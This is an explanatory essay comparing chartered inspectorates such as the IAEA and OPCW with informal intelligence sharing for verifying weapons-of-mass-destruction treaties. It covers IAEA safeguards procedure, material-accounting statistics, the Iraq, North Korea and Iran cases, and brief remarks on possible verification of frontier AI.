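# Who should verify treaties on weapons of mass destruction and AI: chartered, reviewable bodies or informal intelligence sharing

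## The two arrangements and what separates them

Treaties that ban or limit weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, chemical and biological arms) depend on each party knowing, with reasonable confidence, whether the others are complying. Verification means gathering and judging information to decide whether a party is keeping an agreement. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the London research group VERTIC, gives a similar definition. Broadly, states can give this work to an international body with a written mandate, or leave it to their secret services, which watch other countries and share some of what they learn with one another and with inspectors. Most real cases use both, and the dispute is over how much to rely on each, and at what stage.

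Suppose state A believes that state B is making nerve agent in a plant B has never declared. Both belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons. A has satellite pictures of the site and an informant who works there.

A can ask the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the treaty, for a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. Under this treaty B has no right to refuse one, according to a panel of government experts who reported to the United Nations (2007). B knows from the start what it is accused of, and it receives a copy of the report that inspectors write after visiting the plant. The OPCW's 41-state Executive Council then considers whether B has broken its obligations, and a serious case can go on to the UN Security Council.

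A can instead share its assessment only with allies. Its intelligence service passes the assessment to two or three allied services on condition that it goes no further, and they compare it with their own intercepts. A's government may then raise the matter privately with B, brief a few officials at the OPCW, or take more drastic action, as Israel did in 1981 when its air force bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor. *Compliance mechanisms for disarmament treaties* (Dorn and Scott, 2000) recounts that Israel trusted neither Iraq's own reports nor the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons. On this second route B may never hear of the allegation, and if it does, it will probably not see the evidence.

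### Terms

An inspectorate is an international body whose staff inspect and report under a treaty or a Security Council mandate; the OPCW and the IAEA are the best known. A chartered body takes its powers, methods and limits from a public legal instrument, as all the inspectorates discussed here do. Judicial review is examination by an independent court or tribunal of whether a body acted lawfully and on sufficient evidence. A chartered body may not be subject to judicial review, and no existing weapons inspectorate is fully subject to it.

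The other arrangement relies on national technical means, a state's own satellites, sensors and interception used to monitor others. UNIDIR and VERTIC point out that the term is also a euphemism for everything a government knows, including what its intelligence organisations obtain by any method at their disposal, and that negotiators have tended to avoid defining it. Treaties that permit national technical means do so only "in accordance with international law", a phrase meant to rule out espionage. The nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union also forbade each side to interfere with the other's national technical means. Satellite monitoring thus gained a legal standing that spying never had, although a government may combine what it learns from both.

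Intelligence liaison is the confidential exchange of information between secret services, or between a service and an inspectorate. It normally follows originator control, also called the third-party rule, under which the recipient may not share the intelligence further without the supplier's consent. An inspectorate that accepts a document on these terms therefore cannot show it to the accused state, or to the governments that will vote on the case, unless the supplier agrees.

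### Five tasks

Handling an allegation involves five jobs, though writers often treat verification as a single one. Different people, working under different rules, collect information, analyse it, decide whether a state has broken its obligations, enforce the decision, and review whether those who decided did so properly.

*The Role of International Organizations in WMD Compliance and Enforcement* (Findlay 2020), a study by a political scientist and former Australian diplomat, gives the clearest account of how the three standing inspectorates separate analysis from decision-making. Each has a secretariat of international civil servants, who collect and analyse information and take an oath of loyalty to the organisation. Each also has, or will have once its treaty is in force, a governing body of state representatives, which makes the decisions. The public tends to confuse the two. A headline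 announcing that "the IAEA" has found a violation may refer to the judgement of technical staff or to a vote by the 35 governments on its Board of Governors, and these deserve different kinds of trust.

A public vote in a chartered body is political in a way that laboratory results should not be, and it falls short of an impartial verdict. India, for example, has never joined the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), yet as an IAEA member it can sit on the Board that judges other states' nuclear conduct. It had usually been lenient towards Iran, but in 2005 it began voting for resolutions against Iran. Findlay notes that India was eager to secure a nuclear agreement with the United States at the time. This does not show that the resolutions were wrong.

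States also disagree about whether such bodies should decide if a state has broken its obligations. The IAEA's Statute empowers the Board to make a formal finding of non-compliance, and the Board did so against Iraq in 1991 and North Korea in 1993. When diplomats negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, however, the United States insisted that the new organisation should not vote on such questions. The final text does direct the conference of all member states to review compliance, and Dorn and Scott expected its decisions to carry legal authority, but the United States continued to maintain that each state had the final say. The 2007 panel of UN experts, which worked by consensus and included American, Russian and Chinese officials, took a position closer to the American one. It accepted that an international body may verify, but placed "ultimate responsibility" for assessing compliance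 with the states parties.

Enforcement is even further removed from the inspectors. The organisations can do little beyond suspending a state's rights and privileges, such as its vote or its technical assistance. Anything stronger goes to the Security Council, where five permanent members hold a veto. Findlay observes that when the Council cannot agree, it sometimes sends the problem back to the secretariat and demands more verification. The fifth task, review, is largely missing.

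A verification arrangement can carry out one task publicly and another in secret, so calling a whole regime "transparent" or "secret" is not very informative. The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to oversee the destruction of Iraq's prohibited weapons and gave it a public mandate, but much of its information collection relied on American satellite photographs and an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft. The global network that monitors for nuclear explosions has almost the opposite design, since every party can obtain the data and each government draws its own conclusions. Even an ordinary inspection report may have a confidential part to protect trade secrets or military information unrelated to the treaty.

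### What exists today

The main fields differ considerably in their verification arrangements. The table's nuclear, chemical, biological and test-ban entries come mainly from Findlay's 2020 account, and its strategic arms entry is current as of November 2026.

| Field | Who verifies | Who judges compliance | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons (NPT) | IAEA | Board of Governors, 35 states | Operating |
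| Chemical weapons | OPCW | Executive Council, 41 states, and the conference of all parties | Operating |
| Biological weapons | No inspectorate; a support unit of three people | States themselves, with complaint to the Security Council | Treaty in force without verification |
| Nuclear tests | Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization | No binding judgement possible yet; a 51-state council planned | Monitoring network running; treaty not in force |
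| US-Russian strategic arms | Formerly each side's inspectors and national technical means; now national means alone | Each government | New START expired in February 2026 |

The biological row has a gap because major powers blocked a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, as Tefera, Kumar and colleagues recall in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*. They sorted 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by the oversight each provides and found that nearly 40% provide none. By their count, states concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. These figures need care because they combine treaties such as START, under which the two rivals inspected each other, with treaties that rely on an international inspectorate. Mutual inspection is a form of verification, but it doesn't involve a third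 party, which matters for the question of who should verify.

New START, the 2010 treaty that capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year of the other's facilities. The pandemic halted inspections in 2020, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 disrupted them further. By then both governments were relying largely on their own intelligence, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026), so the treaty had lost much of its verification well before it lapsed. No agreed framework that includes China has replaced it, Hilotin (2026) reported in *'No winners in nuclear war'* after the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen that November. The three promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no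 arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

As far as the public record shows, no binding international agreement limits frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Trump said at the time of the Shenzhen meeting that he and Xi agreed guardrails on AI were good, but that created no obligation anyone could verify. Inspectorates for AI exist only as proposals.

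### The case for each side

Those who favour chartered bodies point out that states that break disarmament treaties almost never admit it. North Korea made one excuse after another while it kept inspectors out, and claimed to be in full compliance. Somebody has to sort good explanations from bad ones, and Dorn and Scott argue that this must be an authoritative and respected body. Otherwise the accusation comes from a single country, usually an unfriendly one, and others can dismiss it as hostility.

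A chartered body can also treat states alike, carrying out the same baseline inspections everywhere and keeping its more thorough methods for places where it has credible evidence. It can give its reasons in a report that the inspected state receives and can answer, which gives an honest government a recognised way to clear its name. Few states own reconnaissance satellites, and most learn far more from multilateral verification than they could alone. Patricia Lewis, who directed UNIDIR when it prepared its handbook, argues in *Verification Compliance and Enforcement* (2015) that without a verification system, a handful of national intelligence agencies would judge compliance and everyone else would have to take their word.

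Equal treatment, however, means that the IAEA spends enormous sums checking states that have no intention of cheating, because it inspects based on what a state could do, not what it is thought to intend. Worse, routine inspection can miss the cheating it is meant to detect. Before 1991, Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme from the IAEA, including some 400 tonnes of undeclared uranium, when the Agency's inspections did not extend to searching undeclared sites.

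This failure is the best argument for intelligence services. States don't declare clandestine plants, so someone has to find them through satellites, intercepts and informants. Intelligence services can also act faster, which matters because the usual test of a verification system is whether it has a reasonable chance of catching a militarily significant violation in time for others to respond. A service can warn an ally within hours. A challenge inspection needs a request and, in most treaties, some form of approval, and then a team has to travel with its equipment to a country that may delay it at every stage. Under some agreements, states hardly ever request one because the accusation is so grave.

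Secrecy also protects sources. A published photograph can show an adversary what a satellite can resolve, and a published detail from inside a plant may identify the one person who could have supplied it. If intelligence services had to make public whatever they shared, they would often keep what they know to themselves, and the inspectors would be worse off. Secrecy deters violations too. UNIDIR and VERTIC note that a would-be violator becomes less certain of escaping notice as more sources watch, and being unable to list them all presumably adds to that uncertainty.

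Secret services cannot give a sceptical outsider a reason to believe them, because they work for governments that have interests in the outcome. An inspectorate that depends on one or a few of these services puts its own impartiality in doubt, a danger the same handbook recognises. Technical collection also produces false alarms, and an accused state can do little to expose a mistake in evidence it cannot see.

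Acton (2014), a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, takes a middle position in *International Verification and Intelligence*. He argues that intelligence agencies and inspectorates have complementary strengths and weaknesses. Intelligence agencies are flexible and better at finding the first signs of hidden activity. Inspectorates have the legitimacy to gain access to sites, where they can confirm or disprove what the agencies suspect. Investigations therefore need both, and the two have to share intelligence. Arms control agreements generally permit this, and Acton thinks it became more common during the IAEA's investigation of Iran. He grants that sharing is controversial and carries risks for both parties, but he considers it critical to effective verification and wants it to become more routine.

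The experience of Iraq gives this some support. The UN panel found that data from national means had helped inspectors pinpoint and refine their work there. Acton's argument seems right about collecting information, and it is hard to see how an inspectorate confined to declared sites and public sources could have found what Iraq had hidden. The argument helps much less with the later tasks. A tip about a building is harmless enough if inspectors can go and look, because the finding then rests on what they saw. But if they cannot get in, or the building is empty by the time they do, the secret material has to serve as the evidence. Complementary strengths do not settle who should decide such a case, or how B could defend itself.

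The model of a chartered, reviewable body combines ideas from several sources. Dorn and Scott call for impartial, publicised findings, and Findlay wants to shield technical staff from the politics of the governing body. The demand for judicial review comes mainly from litigation over secret evidence in fields outside arms control. Parts of the model, including the public mandate, the permanent staff and the vote, have existed for decades, but no court yet has the power to examine the findings.

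## What a chartered inspectorate may do: the IAEA model

According to Findlay's *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (2015), the IAEA has more experience of non-compliance than all other multilateral arms control bodies combined. Its procedure is therefore the best guide to what a chartered inspectorate can do when it suspects a state of non-compliance, and what the state can refuse. The Agency draws its powers from its founding Statute of 1957, a safeguards agreement with each state and, with most states, an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access.

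### The Statute and the safeguards agreement

On paper, the IAEA Statute gives inspectors broad powers. They "shall have access at all times to all places and data", and to anyone whose job involves safeguarded material, according to the English text printed in East Germany's law gazette (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1974). The drafters had in mind projects in which the Agency helped a member state with its nuclear work, and Findlay notes that they expected such projects to be its main activity. Most inspections today are instead carried out under the safeguards agreements that the NPT requires every party without nuclear weapons to conclude, which are much narrower than the Statute.

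The template for the IAEA's safeguards agreements is *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. These agreements cover all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities, solely to verify that none of it goes to weapons. A state can avoid these terms by staying out of the NPT, as India, Israel and Pakistan have done; their agreements cover only particular facilities and materials. A state that has joined cannot lawfully refuse an agreement, but it negotiates how inspections will work at each plant in annexes called Subsidiary Arrangements. The attachments for individual facilities are confidential, so the public cannot read all of even a chartered inspectorate's mandate.

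The state can also reject individual inspectors. The Director General, who heads the Agency's staff, proposes each inspector by name, and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board of Governors. The Additional Protocol makes obstruction harder by treating a state that doesn't object within three months as having accepted the inspector.

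### Declarations, accounts and cameras

Routine safeguards work much like a financial audit. The state sends the Agency design information for every nuclear facility and an initial report on all its nuclear material. Plant operators then keep records of each batch, and the state reports every change in stock within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened.

The Agency uses the design information to divide plants into material balance areas, zones in which it can measure whatever enters, leaves or remains. From time to time the operator stops to measure the stock that is physically present. For each area the sum is then:

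material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − measured closing stock

The amount of nuclear material unaccounted for is hardly ever zero, even at a plant that has diverted nothing, because nobody can measure tonnes of powder and liquid perfectly. INFCIRC/153 therefore requires the Agency to state this amount as its technical conclusion, together with the limits of accuracy.

Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. A broken seal shows that someone may have opened a container, and a camera records what moved through a room. The Agency may attach seals or install cameras only where the state has agreed to them in the Subsidiary Arrangements. If a seal or barrier changes unexpectedly in a way that could have allowed unauthorized removal of material, the state must send a special report without delay.

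On a routine inspection, inspectors compare the state's reports with the plant's records, make their own measurements and can obtain duplicates of the operator's samples. The Agency chooses the timing within limits. It must give at least 24 hours' notice for the larger plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and at least a week for most other plants, but it can make some visits unannounced. Inspectors have access only to the records and to agreed "strategic points". The state may send escorts as long as they don't delay the inspectors. If the state believes unusual circumstances call for tighter limits on access, it and the Agency must agree on an arrangement that still lets the Agency do its job, and the Director General reports the arrangement to the Board.

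The Agency also has a limit on how much it may inspect. For a plutonium plant, the maximum is 30 × √E inspector-days a year, where E is the plant's stock or annual throughput in kilograms, whichever is greater. For small plants, the maximum cannot fall below a set level. A plant that handles 8 tonnes a year could receive up to about 2,700 inspector-days, the work of roughly nine full-time inspectors. Because of the square root, the maximum only doubles for a plant four times as large.

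### How much plutonium could go missing

Suppose the 8-tonne plant closes its accounts once a year and its combined measurement errors have a standard deviation of 1% of throughput, or 80 kg. If nobody has taken anything, the material unaccounted for will usually fall within about 80 kg of zero. The Agency has to decide how large a figure should trigger an alarm.

Setting the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations, about 132 kg, limits false alarms to 5%. A real loss of 132 kg would then trigger it only half the time, since measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. To trigger the alarm 95% of the time, the loss must lie another 1.645 standard deviations above the threshold. The total is about 3.3 standard deviations:

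3.29 × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as one "significant quantity", roughly the amount with which it cannot rule out a state making a bomb. The detectable loss is therefore about 33 significant quantities. Removing one would shift the balance by a tenth of a standard deviation and raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%.

This makes safeguards look worse than they are, because real plants can close their books more than once a year. If the same plant balanced its books every month, and the errors shrank in proportion, a sudden theft within one month would be detectable at about 22 kg, or just under three significant quantities. More frequent balances also reveal a theft sooner, and INFCIRC/153 calls for "timely detection". But they also create more chances for a false alarm. With a 5% false-alarm rate each month, an honest plant has a 46% chance of at least one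 false alarm a year.

Theft of a little material each month is harder to detect, and whether monthly accounts help depends on the kind of measurement error. Independent errors partly cancel over twelve months, so the annual sum would reveal a loss of about 76 kg. But if a badly calibrated instrument is wrong in the same direction every month, the errors add up and the smallest detectable loss goes back to 263 kg. The monthly calculation also ignores errors in measuring the material still in the pipes and tanks when the accounts close, which matter more as accounting periods get shorter.

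The simple balance also leaves out seals and cameras, which might record the removal of a container too small to show up in the accounts, so it understates what the Agency can detect. But it overstates this by assuming that the figures are honest, when the operator supplies most of them and the Agency has to check them by sampling.

### Iraq and undeclared sites

None of these refinements would have caught Iraq. Nobody had entered its hundreds of tonnes of undeclared uranium in an opening balance, so they could not appear as a discrepancy. Only the inspections that the Security Council ordered after the 1991 war exposed the weapons programme.

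The law was only partly to blame. INFCIRC/153 already obliged the Agency to ensure that safeguards covered all the material in a state's peaceful activities, which must include material the state should have declared but didn't. It also allowed special inspections away from the usual points. But inspectors lacked routine access to other places and, above all, information about where to look. According to Dorn and Scott, Hans Blix, then Director General, argued that member states should give the Agency all their relevant information, including satellite intelligence. Some reforms were possible under existing agreements, while others needed new legal authority.

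That authority came in the Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997 after four years of work by the Agency's staff. The IAEA described its main aim as assurance "about both declared and possible undeclared activities". Joining is voluntary, so a state can refuse the whole protocol without breaking its safeguards agreement. At the end of March 2023, 141 states had a protocol in force (IAEA 2023).

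The *1998 Protocol Additional to the Agreement* (1998), which thirteen European Union states signed, requires each state to declare its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, including research that uses no nuclear material. The state must also describe every building on each nuclear site, give the locations of its uranium mines, report exports of specialised equipment every quarter and set out its nuclear plans for the next ten years. These declarations give the Agency more to check against its other information, and a state with a secret programme has to keep more false statements consistent.

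Inspectors can follow up with what the protocol calls complementary access. The Agency decides when to seek it, though it may not check declarations "mechanistically or systematically". It normally gives 24 hours' notice, or two hours for another building on a site its inspectors are already visiting. The notice must give the reasons in writing. If the Agency finds an inconsistency, it gives the state an opportunity to explain before asking for access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. Even then, it may not draw a conclusion until the state has had that opportunity. Governments have no comparable right when foreign intelligence services suspect them.

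How much the state can refuse depends on the place:

| Location | What the state owes |
|---|---|
| Any place on a declared nuclear site | Access |
| Other declared locations, such as a factory that makes centrifuge parts | Access or, if it is unable to provide this, every reasonable effort to satisfy the Agency by other means |
| Any other location that the Agency names | Access for environmental sampling or, if it is unable to provide this, every reasonable effort at adjacent locations or by other means |

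At a location in the last row, inspectors first collect samples, which can contain traces of nuclear material. They may look around and use radiation detectors only if the samples do not settle the question. Their rights are therefore weakest at the kind of place where Iraq hid its programme. States would probably not have accepted more, since the same clause lets an international official name any building in their territory. But the arrangement leaves a state determined to cheat some room to argue about what it is "unable" to provide.

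States can also ask for managed access, which restricts what inspectors see in order to protect commercial secrets, physical security or information that would help others build weapons. The United States reserved a much broader right. The State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), an analysis for the Senate, explains that the United States alone decides whether an inspection would reach activities of direct national security significance, and may exclude any inspection that would. For example, it intended to stop the Agency from taking environmental samples at current and former weapons production sites. The American government argued that it owed no safeguards because it was a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, and that its example had encouraged others to sign. Supporters of chartered bodies value equal treatment, but here it applies only among states without nuclear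 weapons.

### The State-Level Concept

The Agency's staff also changed how they reach conclusions. Under the State-Level Concept they consider a country as a whole, while the older approach focused on whether nuclear material was accounted for at each declared facility. According to Findlay, each country has an assigned team that continually reviews what the Agency knows, checks whether it fits the state's declarations and plans future inspections. The team uses inspection results, open sources, commercial satellite images and intelligence from member states. Managers, analysts and inspectors work together on an annual conclusion for each state, and a "red team" occasionally double-checks the result.

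An Agency that works this way is more likely to notice a hidden plant, because a purchase order or a new building can be evidence of one even when all the declared plutonium is in place. It also gives the Secretariat more room for judgement, which some governments have resisted. Outsiders would find that judgement harder to check than a material balance, which has a formula and an error range and can be recalculated by anyone with the data. A conclusion that a country has no secret enrichment plant has no comparable margin of error, and two competent analysts might reasonably weigh the same photographs differently.

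### Who can start or stop a short-notice inspection

If a state's explanations and the results of routine inspections are not enough for the Agency to do its job, the Agency can seek a special inspection, which may go beyond the strategic points. But it must consult the state at once, and under INFCIRC/153 it obtains the additional access "in agreement with the State". A dispute over the need for access can go to the Board and then to arbitration. If the Board considers action "essential and urgent", it can call on the state to act immediately, even if a dispute procedure is under way.

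The Board cannot force a state to admit inspectors, though. When North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, the Board could declare it in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council, but North Korea still did not let the inspectors in.

Challenge inspections under the chemical treaty and on-site inspections under the test-ban treaty both begin with a request from a state. Both treaties also provide for a vote before the inspection, which can block it under the chemical treaty but must approve it under the test-ban treaty.

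| Inspection | Who can request it | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA special inspection | The Agency itself | The state's refusal, which the Board can condemn but not override by force |
| Chemical challenge inspection | Any party to the treaty | A vote against by three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council, within 12 hours |
| Test-ban on-site inspection | Any party, once the treaty is in force | Failure to win 30 votes in the 51-member Executive Council |

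Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council, or 31 members, vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The requesting state therefore needs only 11 members who don't vote against it. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the requesting state needs 30 votes in favour from a council of 51, so 22 members can prevent the inspection by abstaining. An abstention thus helps the requesting state under the chemical weapons treaty and the accused state under the test-ban treaty. Governments that don't want to offend either side tend to abstain, so the difference could easily decide a close case.

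The chemical rule looks much stronger on paper, but no state is known to have requested a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) argue in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that this is partly because states do not invoke such inspections when a great power protects the suspected violator. They conclude that verification should not depend on a government being willing to make the accusation. The IAEA partly meets this concern because its own staff can raise the alarm, but doing so does not give inspectors an automatic right of entry. None of the three treaties has both an inspectorate that can act on its own initiative and access that the accused state cannot block.

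Their article came out of a research sprint that the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University held in April 2026. About 60 people, from graduate students to arms control professionals, spent two days working with the centre's database of arms control agreements. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) uses the same database to examine who does the inspecting under 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements from 1959 to 2015. Of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral treaties, 58 (95%) have the parties inspecting each other. In multilateral agreements, the parties inspect each other under 53% of the mechanisms, bodies created by the treaty inspect under 26%, and existing outside bodies inspect under 21%.

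International bodies operate only 21 of the 99 mechanisms, but they carry out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, in which one state challenges another. Chennery and colleagues infer that institutional credibility matters most when the relationship is adversarial. That may be right, and it fits the argument that an accusation from a rival is easy to dismiss. But most bilateral treaties in this field were between Washington and Moscow, which were adversaries and still preferred to inspect each other. The number of parties could explain much of the result, because it is impractical for a hundred governments to inspect one another.

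Another team from the sprint reached a conclusion less favourable to international bodies. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored agreements from 0 to 100 on the intensity of their verification. START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, scored highest, at 58.69, followed by New START and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the IAEA verified, scored 48.82, and the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. The ranking depends partly on weights the team chose, which favour the number of mechanisms and the depth of access over the independence of the inspectors.

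These findings come from quick work on a small sample. The sprint teams disagree about its size, with Andersson Sundén and colleagues counting 33 treaties and the others 31. The figures also describe what negotiators wrote into treaties, so a challenge procedure counts even if no one has ever used it. They are good evidence that states with many treaty partners have been willing to hand contentious inspections to a common body, but not that such a body catches more cheats.

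### From the inspectors' report to the Security Council

When the IAEA's staff suspect a violation, its Statute requires inspectors to report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board then calls on the state to remedy it and reports the non-compliance to the Security Council, the General Assembly and all IAEA members. According to Findlay, no case has followed this procedure neatly.

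An inspector who finds an anomaly usually tries to resolve it on the spot with the plant operator or a state official. If that fails, the case goes up through a section head and a division director to the Deputy Director General for Safeguards, who decides whether it is credible enough to take to the Director General. The Director General may then speak to the ambassador, write to a minister or visit the capital before telling the Board anything. The Secretariat prefers to settle matters quietly at the lowest level it can. This avoids embarrassing an honest state over a bookkeeping error, or the Agency if its suspicion proves wrong. It also means that any of several officials can stop a case, for good or bad reasons.

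North Korea shows how much depends on inspectors' judgement. At first, the difference between what it had reported and what inspectors found was 60 grams, far too little to register at a plant handling tonnes. The Agency counted 100 grams as a discrepancy, so the case would not have been flagged under a purely numerical rule. Olli Heinonen, one of the inspectors, thought the Director General should know anyway, because he strongly suspected there was more undeclared material and North Korea had not been fully forthcoming. The staff debated the matter at some length before telling the Director General.

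States have never agreed on what counts as non-compliance. The Agency's glossary defines it only as a violation of a safeguards agreement. Since 2003 the Secretariat has not considered itself bound to use the word, and it leaves that judgement to the Board. Findlay approves, because staff can more easily keep a reputation for neutrality if they report evidence and leave the verdict to governments. By 2015 the Secretariat had reported eight states to the Board for violating their agreements. The Board found six of them in non-compliance (Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Romania and Syria), but not Egypt or South Korea. The number found in non-compliance was still six in 2022, according to VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna.

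Under INFCIRC/153, the Board can act if the Agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". It need not find that the state has diverted material or built a weapon. Before acting, the Board must consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. The state may take part in the Board's discussion, but it cannot take the finding to arbitration. This standard makes sense because a state could otherwise defeat any investigation by refusing to let inspectors in. But it places on the accused state much of the burden of showing that no diversion took place.

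The Board used this language against Iran on 12 June 2025. Its resolution, Saudi Gazette reported, declared that Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material at several undeclared locations amounted to non-compliance. It also declared that the Agency was "not able to verify" that no material had been diverted. Eleven of the 35 members abstained and two did not vote.

The resolution postponed a decision on the timing and content of the report to the Security Council that the Statute requires, as the UK government (2025) explained to the Board. The legal texts leave some room for this, because the Board "shall" report non-compliance under the Statute but "may" do so under INFCIRC/153. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, an analysis of the reporting procedure, likewise treats the final steps as ones the Board can take together or in sequence.

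Nearly fifteen months passed before the Board took the next step. In June 2026 it called on Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). On 9 September it voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Gauquelin and Zappei, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Al-Monitor (2026) reported the vote as 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia and China, which have vetoes in the Security Council, voted against along with Niger, but they could not block the decision because no country has a veto on the Board.

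By then the Agency had lacked access to key Iranian nuclear facilities since Israel and the United States attacked the country. The Board could still act, because inspectors who are shut out cannot verify. But the inspectors could no longer find out what had happened to the uranium, so any government that wanted to know had to rely on its own intelligence.

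## Receiving intelligence from states

An inspectorate cannot search a whole country, so it needs to know where to look. Until the early 1990s the IAEA had no settled practice for taking tips from intelligence services. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, a history that Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010) wrote for the US Department of Energy, suggests people tacitly assumed that if a state hid nuclear material, some government would notice and tell the Agency where it was. No government did this for Iraq, even in the year before the 1991 Gulf War, when several were tracking and intercepting purchases for its secret centrifuge programme.

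One reason may be that evidence of a purchase does not identify a building. But at least one government was already suspicious of a building at Tarmiya, which turned out to be a uranium enrichment plant. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the IAEA could have done much with this tip in 1990, because it would have needed much stronger evidence to justify a special inspection.

### The right to accept a tip

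Under the IAEA Statute, members "should" give the Agency whatever information they judge would be helpful. Sharing is therefore voluntary, and the Statute sets no conditions on how a government obtained the information. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that requests a challenge inspection must supply all appropriate information behind its concern, whatever the source. The test-ban treaty is stricter. An informant's report alone would not be enough to request an on-site inspection, because the request must rest on data from the treaty's own monitoring network, technical information that a state lawfully obtained by national technical means, or both.

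The IAEA was legally permitted to use intelligence from states, but Richard Hooper recalls that its Board had always held that the Secretariat should not use information that only some states could provide. Hooper inspected in Iraq and later managed the reform programme that led to the Additional Protocol. His account appears in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of conversations among former inspectors recorded by PNNL, an American national laboratory. The Board's caution was reasonable, because an inspectorate that relied on a few countries' satellites would look hardest at the states those countries distrusted. The Board changed its position in 1993, over North Korea, and the Secretariat has since routinely used third-party information (information about a state that comes from another state or an outside source) in safeguards.

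Some governments still object. By 2012 the IAEA's file on a state could include intelligence alongside inspection data and trade records, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2012). Hibbs (2012), in *Intel Inside*, complained that specialists had spent a decade redesigning safeguards without explaining the changes to the IAEA's members. When the Director General set out the State-Level Concept in 2013, the response was hostile. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* recounts that some states used the occasion to question measures dating from the early 1990s.

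Iran made the objection on legal grounds in 2020, when the Agency wanted access to sites there. Russia in Global Affairs reports that Iran argued that forwarding papers based on the "fabricated information" of intelligence services neither gave the Agency a right to ask nor obliged Iran to respond. The Board still called on Iran to provide access. The argument obviously served Iran's interests, but it pointed to a real difficulty. When a request rests on a document that the supplier won't release, the Agency can explain the request only in general terms.

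### Briefings, viewings and documents

Intelligence services usually edit what they share. *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold War* (Chesterman, 2006) distinguishes three main kinds of secret intelligence: information from people, intercepted communications, and images, now mostly from satellites. Each needs different editing. A service might leave out an informant's job, the time of an intercepted call or the finest detail in a photograph. It can also withhold the raw material and share only its analysts' assessment, which protects the source best but gives inspectors the least to check.

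The supplier then chooses how to deliver what remains:

| Channel | What the inspectorate keeps | What its staff can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oral briefing | Notes, if the supplier allows them | Ask questions and visit the place | People may later disagree about what the supplier claimed |
| Viewing without copies | Notes on an item the staff have seen | Judge the item on the day, with whichever experts the supplier admits | Nobody can compare it with evidence that turns up later |
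| Document handed over | The item, perhaps with parts removed | Compare it with other evidence and return to it years later | A leak could expose the source |

In Iraq, a tip that gave inspectors little more than a location proved useful because they had strong powers of access and could gather the evidence themselves. Before the first team left Vienna in May 1991, it was told to look for centrifuge enrichment at Tarmiya. The location was correct, but the site was designed for a different enrichment method. Iraqi officials called Tarmiya a chemical plant, and the inspectors took photographs and samples. Back in Vienna, an American expert who had worked on enrichment since the Manhattan Project sorted the photographs into two piles. He said one showed a large hall for enriching uranium to about 5% and the other a smaller hall for enriching it further, a typical arrangement for the electromagnetic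 method that the United States had used at Oak Ridge. Iraq later confirmed this.

The same team's leader, Demetrius Perricos, was able to use a single overhead picture of Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, to brief his colleagues. Inspectors had visited Tuwaitha for years, but they had been in only a few buildings, and earth banks about 30 metres high hid much of the site. The picture showed them a large area they had never entered. Later teams received more information from member states. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, it led the second team to hidden enrichment equipment and the sixth to a store of documents on the weapons programme.

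Under originator control, a state that supplies intelligence can decide separately on each later use. It may show a photograph to the Director General and two analysts, then let the inspectors who will travel see it, and still keep it from the Board. Chesterman notes that the few treaties that deal directly with intelligence sharing between allies are classified, so outsiders cannot check what a recipient has promised.

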